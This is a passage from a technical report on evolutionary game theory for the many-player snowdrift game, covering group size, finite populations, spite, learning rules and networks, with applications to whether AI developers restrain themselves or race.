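B(s) = b₂s² + b₁s and C(u) = c₂u² + c₁u.

In a population where everyone invests u, slightly larger investments spread if B′(2u) > C′(u), and slightly smaller ones spread if the inequality is reversed. If the two slopes are equal at some level u*, the population moves towards that level when 2b₂ < c₂. Once everyone invests u*, the payoff of a rare player who invests a different amount v, minus the payoff of the others, is (b₂ − c₂)(v − u*)². If b₂ < c₂, all deviants do worse, and everyone keeps investing the same intermediate amount. If b₂ > c₂, deviants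 on both sides do better, and the population splits into two groups that move apart, which biologists call evolutionary branching.

Both conditions can hold only if 2b₂ < c₂ < b₂ < 0. As investment rises, marginal benefit and marginal cost must both fall, and marginal cost must fall faster. Small and medium contributions then return little for their cost, so it is better to contribute either a lot or nothing.

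For example, let investments range from 0 to 1, with B(s) = 6s − 1.4s² and C(u) = 4.56u − 1.6u². The population first moves to u* = 0.6, where everybody earns 3.02. A rare player who invests nothing then earns 3.10, and one who invests the maximum earns 3.06. Hauert reports that with quadratic functions the two branches separate until they reach the limits of the range, so the population ends up as a mix of full contributors and complete free-riders. The payoffs between these two types are T = 4.6, R = 3.44, S = 1.64 and P = 0, ordered as in a snowdrift game. The stable mix has 59 percent contributors, and everyone in it earns 2.69.

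In this example, players are worse off than before the split, although every step towards it benefited the player who took it. This outcome is usually called the "tragedy of the commune". Hauert (2007) adds that in human societies such unequal contributions could lead to conflict, because they violate accepted notions of fairness. The split can also reverse. As its title indicates, *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* deals with cheaters who merge back into a cooperating population.

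These results explain how the two distinct types assumed in the basic model might arise. With other curves, however, every player contributes the same intermediate amount, so the group doesn't split into cooperators and defectors. AI developers can likewise choose how much to spend on safety or how long to delay a release, so whether they would divide into restrainers and racers depends on the shape of their costs.

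### Groups of varying size

Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, repeated the continuous game with more players, using benefits and costs with the same curvature as in the example above. The population split when everyone played in pairs, but not when players were equally likely to be alone or in a group of three, even though the average group still had two members. A player's own contribution has more influence in a smaller group, and a player who is alone benefits only from his own contribution. Diminishing returns then make extreme contributions a worse choice.

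Brännström and colleagues prove that for payoffs of this form, in which the cost is subtracted from the benefit, enough variation in group size always prevents the split. If the cost instead multiplies the benefit, variation can cause a split. Their example is a social amoeba in which some cells build a stalk that lifts the spores of others. In this case, a split occurs only if group sizes vary.

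In the ordinary game with two choices, what matters most is whether players are sometimes alone. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* describes a population in which players keep leaving groups and joining others, as people do on a pavement or in a playground. A lone cooperator earns b − c and a lone defector earns nothing. If a fraction p_N of groups have N members, and everyone else cooperates, the average gain from cooperating is

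p_1 b − c Σ p_N/N.

If this is positive, a rare defector does worse than the cooperators, so defectors cannot spread. For example, with equal numbers of single players and pairs, this happens when r is below 2/3. If all groups have at least two members, p_1 is zero and defectors can always invade.

If players are attracted to groups in proportion to their size, full cooperation remains stable for r below 6/π² ≈ 0.61, however large the average group becomes. This is surprising because x* falls towards zero in large groups of fixed size, but it depends on averaging over groups, which p_N counts, rather than over players. If there are as many single players as pairs, for example, half the groups are pairs, but they contain two-thirds of the players. Weighting by players changes the critical ratio to p_1, which is 1/2 in this example. Under the same joining rule, p_1 goes to zero as groups get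 larger, so full cooperation loses its protection against free-riders.

Counting groups is right if each player starts a game of a randomly drawn size and only that game contributes to their payoff. If players instead earn payoffs in whatever groups they belong to, which seems closer to what happens on pavements and in playgrounds, then we should count players.

The choice between averaging over groups and averaging over players matters even if nobody is ever alone. Suppose that half of all groups are pairs and half have eight members, with r = 0.5. Averaging over groups gives a stable mix with 51 percent cooperators, almost twice the 26 percent in groups that all have five members. Averaging over players gives only 23 percent, because four-fifths of the players are in the large groups. A claim that varying group sizes promote cooperation therefore needs to specify which average it uses.

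Players may also choose the size of their group. In *Population dynamics and games of variable size*, Hansen and Chalub (2024) let one player decide how many others take part. Without altering the payoffs, they turned coexistence into a contest that either type could win, depending on the starting point, by changing the group size each type preferred. Neither extension gives much reason to hope for full cooperation in a small industry. As long as several AI developers are competing, none of them is in the position of a lone player.

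### Punishing defectors

*Cooperative behavior in N-person evolutionary snowdrift games with punishment* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) adds a third type of player, who gives up some payoff to punish defectors. The three types never persist together. If the cost-to-benefit ratio is high, groups are small and punishment is light, the punishers die out because they lose more by punishing than the punishment achieves. Cooperators and defectors then settle into a mix that doesn't depend on the starting point.

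If the cost-to-benefit ratio is low, groups are large and punishment is severe, the defectors die out instead. Larger groups therefore help cooperation here, perhaps because a defector meets more punishers in them. Once the defectors are gone, punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same because there is nobody left to punish, and their proportions settle at levels that depend on the starting point. Nothing in the model then keeps punishers common enough to defend the population against new defectors.

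### Which effects of group size remain

Under most of these changes, the share of cooperators still falls as groups grow. It falls whether cooperators split the cost or each pay all of it, and also in the example where the benefit grows in proportion to group size. It also falls with a fixed threshold. With M = 2 and r = 0.5, the stable share of cooperators is 0.90 in groups of three, 0.59 in groups of five and 0.30 in groups of ten. The unstable point falls too, from 0.145 to 0.079 and 0.037, so cooperation can take hold in larger groups from a smaller initial share of cooperators.

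Group size has a different effect when the threshold grows with the group than when one or two players can do the job, even with the same r. If half the members must cooperate, the stable share of cooperators falls only slightly, from 0.70 in groups of ten to 0.67 in groups of twenty. The unstable point rises from 0.23 to 0.30, so a population can start with more cooperators and still end in all-defection.

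The finding that larger groups fail more often is less robust. It holds when the benefit is fixed, whether restrainers split the cost or each bear it in full. It also holds with a threshold of two restrainers, where the failure rate rises from 3 percent in groups of three to 14 percent in groups of ten. But larger groups fail less often if the benefit per person grows in proportion to group size.

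In *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, Peña and Nöldeke (2023) prove that, at every group size, the stable mix in a many-player snowdrift game has less cooperation than would maximise the average payoff. They define these games by three properties: full cooperation gives a higher average payoff than full defection, each cooperator benefits the others on balance, and the gains change sign once, from positive to negative. The level of cooperation that maximises the average payoff need not be full cooperation. In groups of ten where each cooperator bears the full cost and r = 0.5, the average payoff is highest, about 0.82b, when 28 percent cooperate. At the stable mix only 7 percent cooperate, and the average payoff is 0.5b, the same as if everyone cooperated.

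The number of AI companies alone is therefore not enough to predict how many will restrain themselves. Predicting this also requires knowing how many must do so for restraint to have any effect, and whether that number, the cost of restraint and its benefit change when another company enters.

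## Small populations and the case where everyone plays in one group

The calculations so far assume a population so large that any one group is a negligible part of it. But the leading AI developers are few, and each is affected by what all the others do. In a small population, a cooperator's help goes to a noticeable share of the players it competes with, and chance can eliminate a behaviour.

### Drawing groups from a small population

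Suppose that k of the Z players in a population cooperate, and that groups of N form by drawing players at random. Nobody can be drawn twice for the same group, so the odds of drawing a cooperator change with every draw. The odds also depend on a player's own behaviour, because a cooperator has k − 1 other cooperators as possible companions, while a defector has k. This difference of one doesn't matter in a very large population.

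Souza and colleagues therefore replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric one, which describes draws without replacement. The probability that a defector meets j cooperators is

C(k, j) C(Z−k−1, N−1−j)/C(Z−1, N−1),

and for a cooperator, k − 1 replaces k and Z − k replaces Z − k − 1.

The case of a single cooperator needs only simple counting. All its companions defect, so it does the job alone and earns b − c. A defector earns b if the cooperator happens to be in its group. The defector has N − 1 companions out of Z − 1 other players, so this happens with probability (N − 1)/(Z − 1). The cooperator earns more than the average defector if

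b − c > b(N − 1)/(Z − 1), or r < (Z − N)/(Z − 1).

In a finite population, a single cooperator raises the defectors' average payoff, and raises it more in larger groups. This effect vanishes when there are infinitely many defectors, so the condition in an infinite population is just r < 1 for any group size.

If a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors, several cooperators do too. To see this, let Q(k) be the probability that all of a defector's companions defect. Cooperators earn more than defectors when

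(Z/(Nk)) [1/Q(k) − 1 + k/Z] < 1/r.

The bracket is zero at k = 0 and rises more and more steeply with k, so the bracket divided by k also rises. If the inequality fails for some number of cooperators, it fails for every larger number.

The table applies these formulas to 50 players. For r = 0.5, the last two columns give the number of cooperators at which both behaviours earn the same, first from the infinite-population equation and then with draws from only 50 players.

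| Group size N | Lone cooperator earns more if r is below | Balance point, infinite-population equation | Balance point, 50 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.918 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.612 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.204 | 1.6 | none |
| 50 | 0 | 1.3 | none |

The infinite-population equation overestimates cooperation only slightly for groups of five. For groups of twenty it gives almost twice the correct level, and for groups of forty it predicts a stable mix that doesn't exist. Cooperation could still be advantageous in groups of 49, but only if the benefit to each player were more than 49 times the cost of the whole job.

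### Six players in one group

When N = Z, the whole population plays a single game. With six players, b = 1 and c = 0.5, a lone cooperator earns 0.5 and the other five players earn 1. If players copy only those who earn more, the cooperator may copy a defector, but no defector copies the cooperator. Eventually the cooperator switches, and all six earn 0.

Starting with more cooperators doesn't help. Three cooperators earn 0.83 each while the defectors earn 1, and defectors also earn more with any other number of cooperators. Everyone is in the same group and gets the same benefit, so payoffs differ only by the cost that cooperators bear. This is true regardless of how large the benefit is, how many cooperators are needed or how they divide the work. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) excludes the one-group case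 from its analysis because whoever contributes least always has the highest fitness, so the population inevitably ends up contributing nothing.

The cooperator who switches gives up 0.5, but each of the five others loses 1, so the switch moves that player from last place to a tie. This is the spite effect, in which an act that lowers one's own payoff succeeds because it lowers rivals' payoffs even more. Souza and colleagues credit the biologist Hamilton with first describing it, in 1970, and the economist Mark Schaffer built it into a definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations in 1988. The player who switches need not intend any harm, because imitation depends on relative payoffs.

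Spite also explains the condition on r in smaller groups. A lone cooperator who stops cooperating loses b − c, and the other players lose b(N − 1)/(Z − 1) on average. Stopping improves the player's relative position if the second loss is larger, that is, if r exceeds (Z − N)/(Z − 1). When r is between that value and 1, cooperating alone raises a player's own payoff but makes others less likely to copy that player.

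The outcome for the six players therefore depends on how they learn. A lone cooperator who chose the best response to the others' choices would keep cooperating, because a payoff of 0.5 is better than 0. Six AI developers competing in one market are in the same position. If one restrainer is enough and b > c, a lone restrainer does better than it would by racing, but the five racers benefit more. Restraint would disappear if developers imitated whichever company was doing best, or if investors moved their money to that company.

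Souza and colleagues apply the one-group result to their example of an Amish community building a church. The whole community is called on to help and shares the benefit, so their model predicts that spite will undermine cooperation. They remark that such communities often use enforcement to ensure collective action, but the model does not include enforcement.

### Imitation with occasional mistakes

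Players who copy only better earners can never move against the payoffs. Souza and colleagues use a more forgiving rule, the pairwise-comparison or Fermi rule. It picks two players, A and B, at random, and B adopts A's behaviour with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are their average payoffs and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 payoffs make no difference and p is always 1/2. With β = 10/b, B copies a player who is 0.1b ahead with probability 0.73 and one who is 0.1b behind with probability 0.27.

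The gradient of selection is the probability that the number of cooperators rises by one, minus the probability that it falls by one:

g(k) = (k/Z)((Z − k)/Z) tanh[β(f_C(k) − f_D(k))/2].

The first two factors reflect how often the two players picked are of different kinds, since nothing changes when both behave alike. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same sign as the payoff difference, so the intensity β affects how quickly the population changes but not the points at which the direction of change reverses.

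If the six players in one group used this rule, a lone cooperator could take over by luck. With β = 2/b, the probability would be about 3 percent, compared with one in six if payoffs had no influence. A lone defector among five cooperators would have a 30 percent chance of taking over.

Souza and colleagues calculated the gradient for a population of 50. In groups of 20, with thresholds from 1 to 20 cooperators, the stable and unstable points followed much the same pattern as in an infinite population.

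They then held the threshold at five cooperators and the benefit at five times the cost, and varied the group size. The range in which cooperators do better than defectors narrowed as groups grew. With their payoffs, this range runs from 11 to 36 cooperators in groups of ten, from 6 to 18 in groups of 20, and from 5 to 7 in groups of 40. In a single group of 50, cooperators never do better.

When everyone plays in one group, cooperators are always at a disadvantage, however large the benefit. Souza and colleagues conclude the same for small populations and for groups nearly as large as the population. But if the group is at all smaller than the population, a large enough benefit gives cooperators an advantage at some mix of cooperators and defectors. For example, when pairs are drawn from six players, a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors whenever r is below 0.8.

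### Contributions of any size in a finite population

Spite also matters when players can choose how much to contribute. Molina and Earn (2024), in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability*, prove that many games with a cooperative stable strategy in an infinite population have none in a finite population if group size exceeds a critical proportion of the population. The population then moves toward contributing nothing from any starting level, and that outcome is stable. The result holds for any rule by which payoff differences change the numbers of each type (a selection process), as long as the type with the higher payoff is expected to grow.

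Molina (2016) works through a condition of this kind in *The good, the finite, and the infinite*, a doctoral thesis that includes a chapter written with Earn. The population size is constant, and groups form at random. As in Hauert's two-player game, each payoff is B(total contribution) − C(own contribution). Fitness rises in proportion to payoff. At most two contribution levels are present at a time, and they differ only slightly.

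Suppose that everybody contributes X, except for one player who contributes slightly more. Each extra unit costs this player C′(X) and adds B′(NX) to the payoff of every member of the group. The player's companions make up (N − 1)/(Z − 1) of its competitors, so the average competitor gains that fraction of the added benefit. The player's lead over the average competitor therefore changes by

B′(NX)(Z − N)/(Z − 1) − C′(X)

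per extra unit. The factor (Z − N)/(Z − 1) is the limit on r for a lone cooperator, and it appears here for the same reason: part of what a player adds to the benefit goes to its rivals.

A population can settle at a positive contribution only where this expression is zero. In an infinite population the factor is 1, so the condition is B′ = C′. In a finite population where B′ = C′ and contributing is costly, players who contribute slightly less get higher payoffs than the others, and selection favours them replacing everyone else.

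To find out when cooperation disappears entirely, Molina measures contributions by their cost, so that C′ = 1. The benefit is S-shaped, and raising the group's total is worth its cost only over a middle range. Molina assumes that no player would gain by contributing the ideal total alone, but that each gains by contributing an equal share if everyone else does. These assumptions ensure that an infinite population has a stable cooperative strategy.

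Let s be the steepest slope of the benefit curve. The expression above can reach zero only if s is at least (Z − 1)/(Z − N). No cooperative stable strategy exists if

N/Z > 1 − 1/s + 1/(sZ),

where the right side is the critical proportion. It depends slightly on the size of the population, as Molina and Earn also report in 2024.

In an example that Molina plots, the steepest slope is about 1.05, so the critical proportion is just under 5 percent in very large populations. With groups of ten, the stable contribution per member is about 4.4 in an infinite population and about 4.2 in a population of 190. In a population of 180, no positive contribution is stable, and everybody ends up contributing nothing. A small drop in population size can therefore end cooperation with little decline in contributions beforehand.

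Molina and Earn say that cooperation can vanish in a finite population "no matter how large". This is correct if groups grow with the population. With 20 groups in Molina's example, cooperation persists in groups of 23 but not 24 or more. But if the group size stays the same, adding enough groups always restores the cooperative strategy.

The drivers' game with b > c falls outside Molina's assumptions because a driver gains even by doing the whole job alone, so it needed the separate calculation above. In that calculation, the stable mix also disappears once each group makes up too much of the population.

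In the 2021 paper by Molina and Earn, a new type that earns less than the others while rare always dies out in an infinite population, but in a finite one it may become common by chance and then earn more. One of the paper's examples has 200 players in groups of five. New types earned less than the rest at first, but in 10 million simulations for each type, some took over more often than the one time in 200 that chance alone would give.

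For types that differ only slightly from the rest, this reversal requires a benefit that grows at an increasing rate as contributions rise. If each extra unit of contribution adds no more benefit than the one before, the paper's conditions guarantee that a cooperative strategy that is stable in an infinite population has a close counterpart in any sufficiently large finite population, whatever the selection process.

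### How long a mix lasts

Even where a balance point exists, a finite population cannot stay near it forever. Under the Fermi rule, the number of cooperators fluctuates by chance and eventually reaches 0 or Z. Everyone then behaves the same way, so copying others changes nothing. This state, called fixation, is permanent unless new behaviours appear.

How long a population takes to lose its last cooperator depends on how strongly payoffs favor cooperators below the balance point, since the population has to keep losing cooperators despite that advantage. When there are k cooperators, the ratio of the probability of losing one to that of gaining one is e^(−β(f_C(k) − f_D(k))). The product of these ratios shows how unlikely the whole run of losses is.

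For 50 players with r = 0.5 and β = 10/b, and starting near the balance point, the standard formulas for such processes give these average times:

| Group size N | Comparisons before cooperators vanish | Comparisons per player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 100 billion | about 2 billion |
| 10 | about 110,000 | about 2,200 |
| 20 | about 480 | about 10 |

In groups of five, the mix will eventually end, but it is permanent for most practical purposes. In groups of 20, it barely exists because the balance point is fewer than two cooperators, and one or two chance switches to defection can remove them.

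Population size matters just as much. Ten players in groups of five would keep their mix for about 50 comparisons, while fifty players would keep theirs for 100 billion. In large populations with groups of five, each additional player multiplies the expected duration by about 1.7. With weaker selection, at β = 1/b, the multiplier is about 1.06. Calling a mix stable in a small population therefore means little without saying how strongly players respond to payoffs.

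Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013), in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, give a baseline for takeover times in a similar process, where one player reproduces and another dies at each step. If payoffs make no difference, a single mutant that takes over a population of Z players by chance needs Z(Z − 1) steps on average, or 2,450 for 50 players. A successful takeover by a behaviour with an advantage may take longer than this if the advantage shrinks as the behaviour becomes common. Wu and colleagues found that this slowdown is greater in games with more players.

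The number of players may also change. *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations* (Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, 2015) models players who compete in pairs, where those who earn more are less likely to die. In snowdrift games, the numbers of both types fluctuate around their balance until one type dies out by chance. The other then settles at its own population size and eventually dies out too. The whole population's expected time to extinction grows rapidly with its size, so the infinite-population equations can remain a good approximation for a long time.

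### New behaviours and the small-mutation limit

Fixation need not be permanent if players occasionally try a different behaviour for reasons unrelated to payoffs. Biologists call this mutation, but the change could also come from an experiment or new management. Suppose the 50 players in groups of five have just lost their last cooperator, and one player then switches to cooperating. At r = 0.5 and β = 10/b, cooperation has a more than 98 percent chance of spreading back to the balance point.

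If such switches happen once in a million comparisons, the population spends almost all its time near the stable mix. Wu and colleagues point out that fixation is no longer useful if new mutants appear while earlier ones are still at intermediate numbers. They then measure the average share of each behaviour over a long period.

Many models make the opposite assumption, that mutation is extremely rare. Each mutant then either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. In this small-mutation limit, the population is uniform nearly all the time, and the model only has to track how often it changes from all defectors to all cooperators and back. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the ratio of time spent in all-cooperation to time spent in all-defection is

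e^(β Σ [f_C(k) − f_D(k)]),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to Z − 1. This simplifies the mathematics considerably, but it rules out a lasting mix by assumption. For the 50 players in groups of five, the waiting time between mutations would have to be much longer than the 100 billion comparisons for which the mix lasts.

The rare-mutation limit can be badly misleading for a snowdrift game. At r = 0.5, under this limit, the population spends almost all its time in all-defection and less than one ten-billionth of it in all-cooperation. With more frequent mutation, about 12 of the 50 players would usually be cooperating.

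A small change in cost can also reverse the prediction. In the small-mutation limit, the population is all defectors more than 99 percent of the time at r = 0.42, but all cooperators 98 percent of the time at r = 0.38. The balance point moves only from 14 to 15 cooperators between these values. Some evolutionary models of AI races use this limit, so their results cannot show a lasting mix of restrainers and racers, even if the payoffs would support one.

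## Other learning rules and networks

When six players share one game and copy whoever earns more, they all end up defecting. If they respond only to their own payoffs instead, the group usually keeps at least one cooperator.

### Best response

Suppose again that b = 1 and c = 0.5, and that one randomly chosen player at a time takes the action with the highest payoff, given what the other five are doing. As in the crossroads example, that player cooperates only when nobody else does.

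If all six players start as defectors, the first to get a turn switches to cooperating, and after that nobody gains by changing. If all six start as cooperators, players switch to defecting as their turns come up, until only the last one still waiting for a turn is cooperating. This takes 8.7 turns on average. The group always settles at exactly one cooperator, who earns 0.5 from then on while the others earn 1.

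There are six equilibria, one for each player, and the order of the early turns determines which one the group reaches. If AI developers learned this way, one of them might end up as the only restrainer just because it was the first to review its policy.

Consider a running total of the gains, which is 0 with no cooperators and increases or decreases by the next value of the gain function with each added cooperator. For one to six cooperators, the totals are 0.5, 0.25, 0.08, −0.04, −0.14 and −0.23. When a player switches, the total changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, which makes this a potential game. Best responses can only raise the total, so play always stops at one cooperator, where the total is highest.

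If all six players choose at the same moment, each responds to choices the others are about to change. Six defectors all start cooperating, then all stop, and so on. Groups that start with two to five cooperators fall into the same cycle, and only a group with exactly one cooperator stays unchanged. Players in the cycle alternate between earning 0 and 0.92, for an average of 0.46, which is less than a lone cooperator gets. Less regular timing breaks the cycle. If each player reconsiders with probability one-half in every round, a group of six defectors takes 3.6 rounds on average to reach exactly one cooperator.

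### Aspiration learning

A player may not know what others earn, or even what they do. Under aspiration learning, players compare their own payoff with a target and tend to switch when it disappoints them. Du, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, give every player the same target α. At each step, one randomly chosen player with average payoff π switches behaviour with probability

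1/(1 + e^(−ω(α − π))),

where ω measures how strongly payoffs matter. This is the Fermi rule with the target in place of another player's payoff. Because disappointed players switch even when everybody behaves alike, neither behaviour can disappear for good.

Du and colleagues apply the rule to the drivers' game with 100 players in groups of five and ten. When payoffs matter only slightly, cooperators make up more than half of the population on average if

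Σ C(N−1, k)/(k + 1) < b/c,

where k runs from 0 to N − 1. The sum equals (2^N − 1)/N, so this is the same as the condition for the stable mix in a very large population to exceed one-half. For imitation, the corresponding condition replaces every C(N−1, k) with 1.

| Group size N | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed under aspiration learning | Ratio needed under imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
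| 5 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 102.3 | 2.9 |

Imitation and aspiration learning give the same result in two-player games, but in larger groups a cooperating majority is much harder to reach under aspiration learning. This is because aspiration learners who barely respond to payoffs switch almost at random, so about half of them cooperate at any time, and a player in a large group is nearly always with other cooperators. The condition for imitation, by contrast, assumes the small-mutation limit, which gives mixes with few cooperators, where cooperating gives the higher payoff, as much weight as the other mixes.

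Du and colleagues also calculated the average share of cooperators for stronger responses to payoffs, with c = 1, a target of 1 and benefits of 1.5 and 15. Cooperators were in the majority only when the benefit was high and the group small, as the condition predicts. The condition predicts only which behaviour is more common, not the size of the majority, and with weak responses the average share stays close to one-half whatever the payoffs.

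When payoffs matter only slightly, the target has almost no effect on the average share. It matters a great deal to players who respond strictly, always switching when they fall short of the target and never otherwise. Suppose that the six players with b = 1 and c = 0.5 do this:

- With a target of 0.4, only a group without a cooperator disappoints anybody. One player then starts cooperating, and everyone is content. A group that starts with several cooperators keeps them all.
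- With a target of 0.95, cooperators are always disappointed, and defectors are disappointed only when nobody cooperates. Cooperators drop out until none are left. The next player to get a turn then takes on the job, and gives it up again at his own next turn. The group has a cooperator six-sevenths of the time, and the job passes around at random.
- With a target above 1, nobody is ever content. Everyone keeps switching, and three players cooperate on average.

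These players do not compare themselves with one another, so the spite effect cannot arise. A company that judged its safety policy against its own revenue target would abandon the policy if the target were too high for a restrainer to meet, but not merely because competitors were earning more.

### Reinforcement learning and sorting

Under reinforcement learning, each player keeps a score for each action and adds every payoff to the score of the action that earned it. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its score. Players need to know only their own payoffs. Stochastic fictitious play also credits the unused action with what it would have earned, so players must also know the payoff rule and what the others did.

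Economists have studied both rules in market entry games. Staying out pays a fixed amount v, and entering pays v + h(K − m), where K is the market's capacity, m is the number of entrants and h scales the gain or loss from entering. If K is between 1 and 2, entering is worthwhile only when nobody else enters, just as shovelling is worthwhile only when nobody else shovels. Entering harms other entrants, whereas shovelling helps the other players, but this difference doesn't affect the behaviour of players who respond only to their own gain.

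Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, prove that if the same players keep meeting and K is not a whole number, reinforcement learning leads with probability one to sorting, an equilibrium in which some players always enter and the rest always stay out. With K between 1 and 2, exactly one player enters. *The minority game* (2007) describes stochastic fictitious play as settling at slightly perturbed versions of these equilibria, because the rule leaves every action some chance of being chosen.

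The drivers' game shows how differences between players grow. With six players, b = 1 and c = 0.5, everyone is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if all cooperate with probability 0.216. Suppose that one player cooperates with probability 0.30 and the other five with probability 0.20, which leaves the average almost unchanged. The first player's companions all cooperate less often than the indifference level, so the first player earns 0.020 more on average by cooperating than by defecting. Each of the others has the first player as a companion, and earns 0.006 less by cooperating. The first player therefore learns to cooperate more and the others less.

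Duffy and Hopkins show that expected changes under reinforcement learning resemble a replicator equation with a separate share for each player. Let ε_i be a small deviation of player i from the common mix. Under that equation,

dε_i/dt = −A Σ ε_j,

where A is positive and the sum runs over all players except i. If all six players deviate by the same amount, the deviation shrinks at rate 5A. If their deviations add up to zero, the other five deviations sum to −ε_i, so each deviation grows at rate A. The mix is therefore a saddle point, which attracts play from some directions and repels it in others. The group's average returns to the mix five times as fast as the differences between players grow. An observer may see the right average long before anyone settles into a role.

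Duffy and Hopkins's proof covers market entry games, in which payoffs change linearly with the number of entrants. The drivers' payoffs aren't linear, but the running total from the best-response case extends the result for the replicator equation to them. The expected value of this total never falls while players adjust their probabilities separately, so the players can't cycle for ever. The common mix remains a saddle point.

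Among these six players, nobody cooperates in 23 percent of rounds. Sorting would eliminate those rounds and raise the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.92, although the cooperator would get only 0.5.

Partial sorting is also possible. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, lists equilibria in which some players always enter, others never do, and the rest randomise. In the drivers' game, three of the six players might never cooperate while the other three each cooperate with probability 0.44. Duffy and Hopkins found that such equilibria are also saddle points in market entry games, so learning should not end at one either.

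How long sorting takes is less certain. Perepelitsa (2015), in *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting*, estimates that the average entry rate approaches capacity after about 1/(Nh) rounds, while sorting becomes noticeable only after about 1/(Nh²). With 1,000 players and h = 0.0001, these are roughly 10 and 100,000 rounds. His derivation is partly heuristic and assumes many players who each learn in tiny steps. It also neglects a player's own effect on the number of entrants. This effect makes the players diverge in the six-player calculation, so his formulas are a poor guide to small groups.

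Under reinforcement learning, scores also accumulate, so each new payoff changes the probabilities less than the one before. Long-run predictions may therefore be a poor guide to the first few dozen rounds. In Duffy and Hopkins's own experiments, the speed of sorting depended on what people could see of each other's choices. AI developers meet the theory's main condition because the same few companies face each other repeatedly, but they make far fewer major decisions than these models assume.

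### Two populations

Large populations can sort as well if players come in two recognisable kinds. Suppose that drivers from the north always meet drivers from the south, and that each side copies only its own members. With b = 4 and c = 2, the two shares of cooperators, x and y, follow

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 3x).

The share who shovel can stay at two-thirds on both sides, which is the stable mix for a single population. But if 70 percent of northerners and 60 percent of southerners shovel, a northerner gains 0.2 on average by shovelling and a southerner loses 0.1. Shovelling then spreads in the north and declines in the south until all northerners shovel and all southerners wait. If the south starts with the larger share, the roles reverse. The two sides reach the two-thirds mix only if they start at exactly the same share, so that point is again a saddle.

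A convention such as "latecomers retreat" can replace random behaviour in this way, but whether it does depends on who meets whom. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen, 2025) models two populations that imitate separately but play in groups drawn from both. The game is a public goods game that players can decline to join, not a snowdrift game, but one feature of the mathematics carries over. All players face the same average payoffs, so the odds of cooperating change by the same factor in both populations.

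For drivers in groups of five with r = 0.5, this means that existing differences persist but don't grow into fixed roles. Two equally large populations that start with 40 and 10 percent cooperators settle at about 42 and 11 percent, with the usual overall average of 26 percent. Sorting therefore requires the two kinds of player to face different companions as well as imitate separately.

*Two interacting populations with self-interactions and incompatible preferences, playing snowdrift games* analyzes two populations with conflicting preferences whose members play both within and across populations. Both populations stay mixed if two payoff parameters are equal in size. If the parameters differ and the populations are equally strong, everyone in both populations ends up uncooperative.

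### Networks

Players may also interact only with neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma this often helps cooperators, because they form clusters and benefit from one another. In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a cooperating neighbour is to defect, so defectors at the edge of a cluster benefit too.

Hauert and Doebeli (2004) studied the two-player game on lattices in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) summarises their finding as showing that cooperation can fall below its level in the stable mix of an unstructured population.

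Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012), in *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, found a similar pattern with more players. They simulated 1,000 players on a regular network, each with four neighbours. Each player took part in five five-player games, one centred on that player and one on each neighbour, and copied neighbours by the Fermi rule. When r was below about 0.3, the network raised cooperation above its level in an unstructured population. Above 0.3, cooperators died out in most runs.

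At r = 0.15, the stable mix in an unstructured population has 51 percent cooperators, but the networked population moved towards full cooperation whether it started with 1 percent or 70 percent cooperators. When it started at 70 percent, cooperation fell before it rose because isolated cooperators disappeared first, leaving those with cooperating neighbours. Low costs combined with clustering can therefore replace the stable mix with cooperation, while high costs can replace it with defection.

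The sudden change at 0.3 depends on the shape of the network. In the doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*, Santos (2012) compared a ring with a network in which each player still has four neighbours, but they are chosen at random. On the random network, the share of cooperators declined smoothly as r rose.

The starting arrangement also affected the direction of change. At r = 0.7 on the random network, cooperators placed at random tended to decrease from any initial number. When Santos instead placed them so that each had a cooperating neighbour, the initial change was towards a mix. She measured these directions before the population had evolved, so they show only where it would first move, not where it would end.

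More recent work varies whom players consult. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, consider players who each belong to several groups. A player looks at q members in each of s groups, and is slightly more likely to copy those who earn more. The effect of this rule on cooperation depends only on the probability that two of the consulted players come from different groups,

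(sq − q)/(sq − 1).

Consulting two members in each of four groups therefore has the same effect as consulting three in each of five, because the probability is 6/7 in both cases. The higher this probability, the lower the benefit-to-cost ratio at which selection favours cooperation in the many-player snowdrift game. This is likely because defectors always look better than cooperators in the same group, whereas comparing across groups can show that groups with cooperators do better.

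Lin and colleagues prove the result for networks where every player belongs to the same number of groups, all groups are the same size, and payoffs affect imitation only weakly. They use "favoured" to mean that cooperators starting from a given share of the population are more likely to take over than defectors starting from the same share. The result therefore does not show whether a mix would last.

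In *NetworkGames* (2025), language-model agents with assigned personalities played the two-player snowdrift game. Here too, cooperation was higher on regular networks than on networks with random shortcuts or highly connected hubs.

None of these network effects can help when everyone is in one group. If six AI developers all affect each other, none of them can see restraint succeed in another group. The learning rule then determines the outcome, as the table shows for six players with b = 1 and c = 0.5.

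| Learning rule | What a player needs to know | Outcome in one group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of better earners | Others' behaviour and payoffs | Everyone defects |
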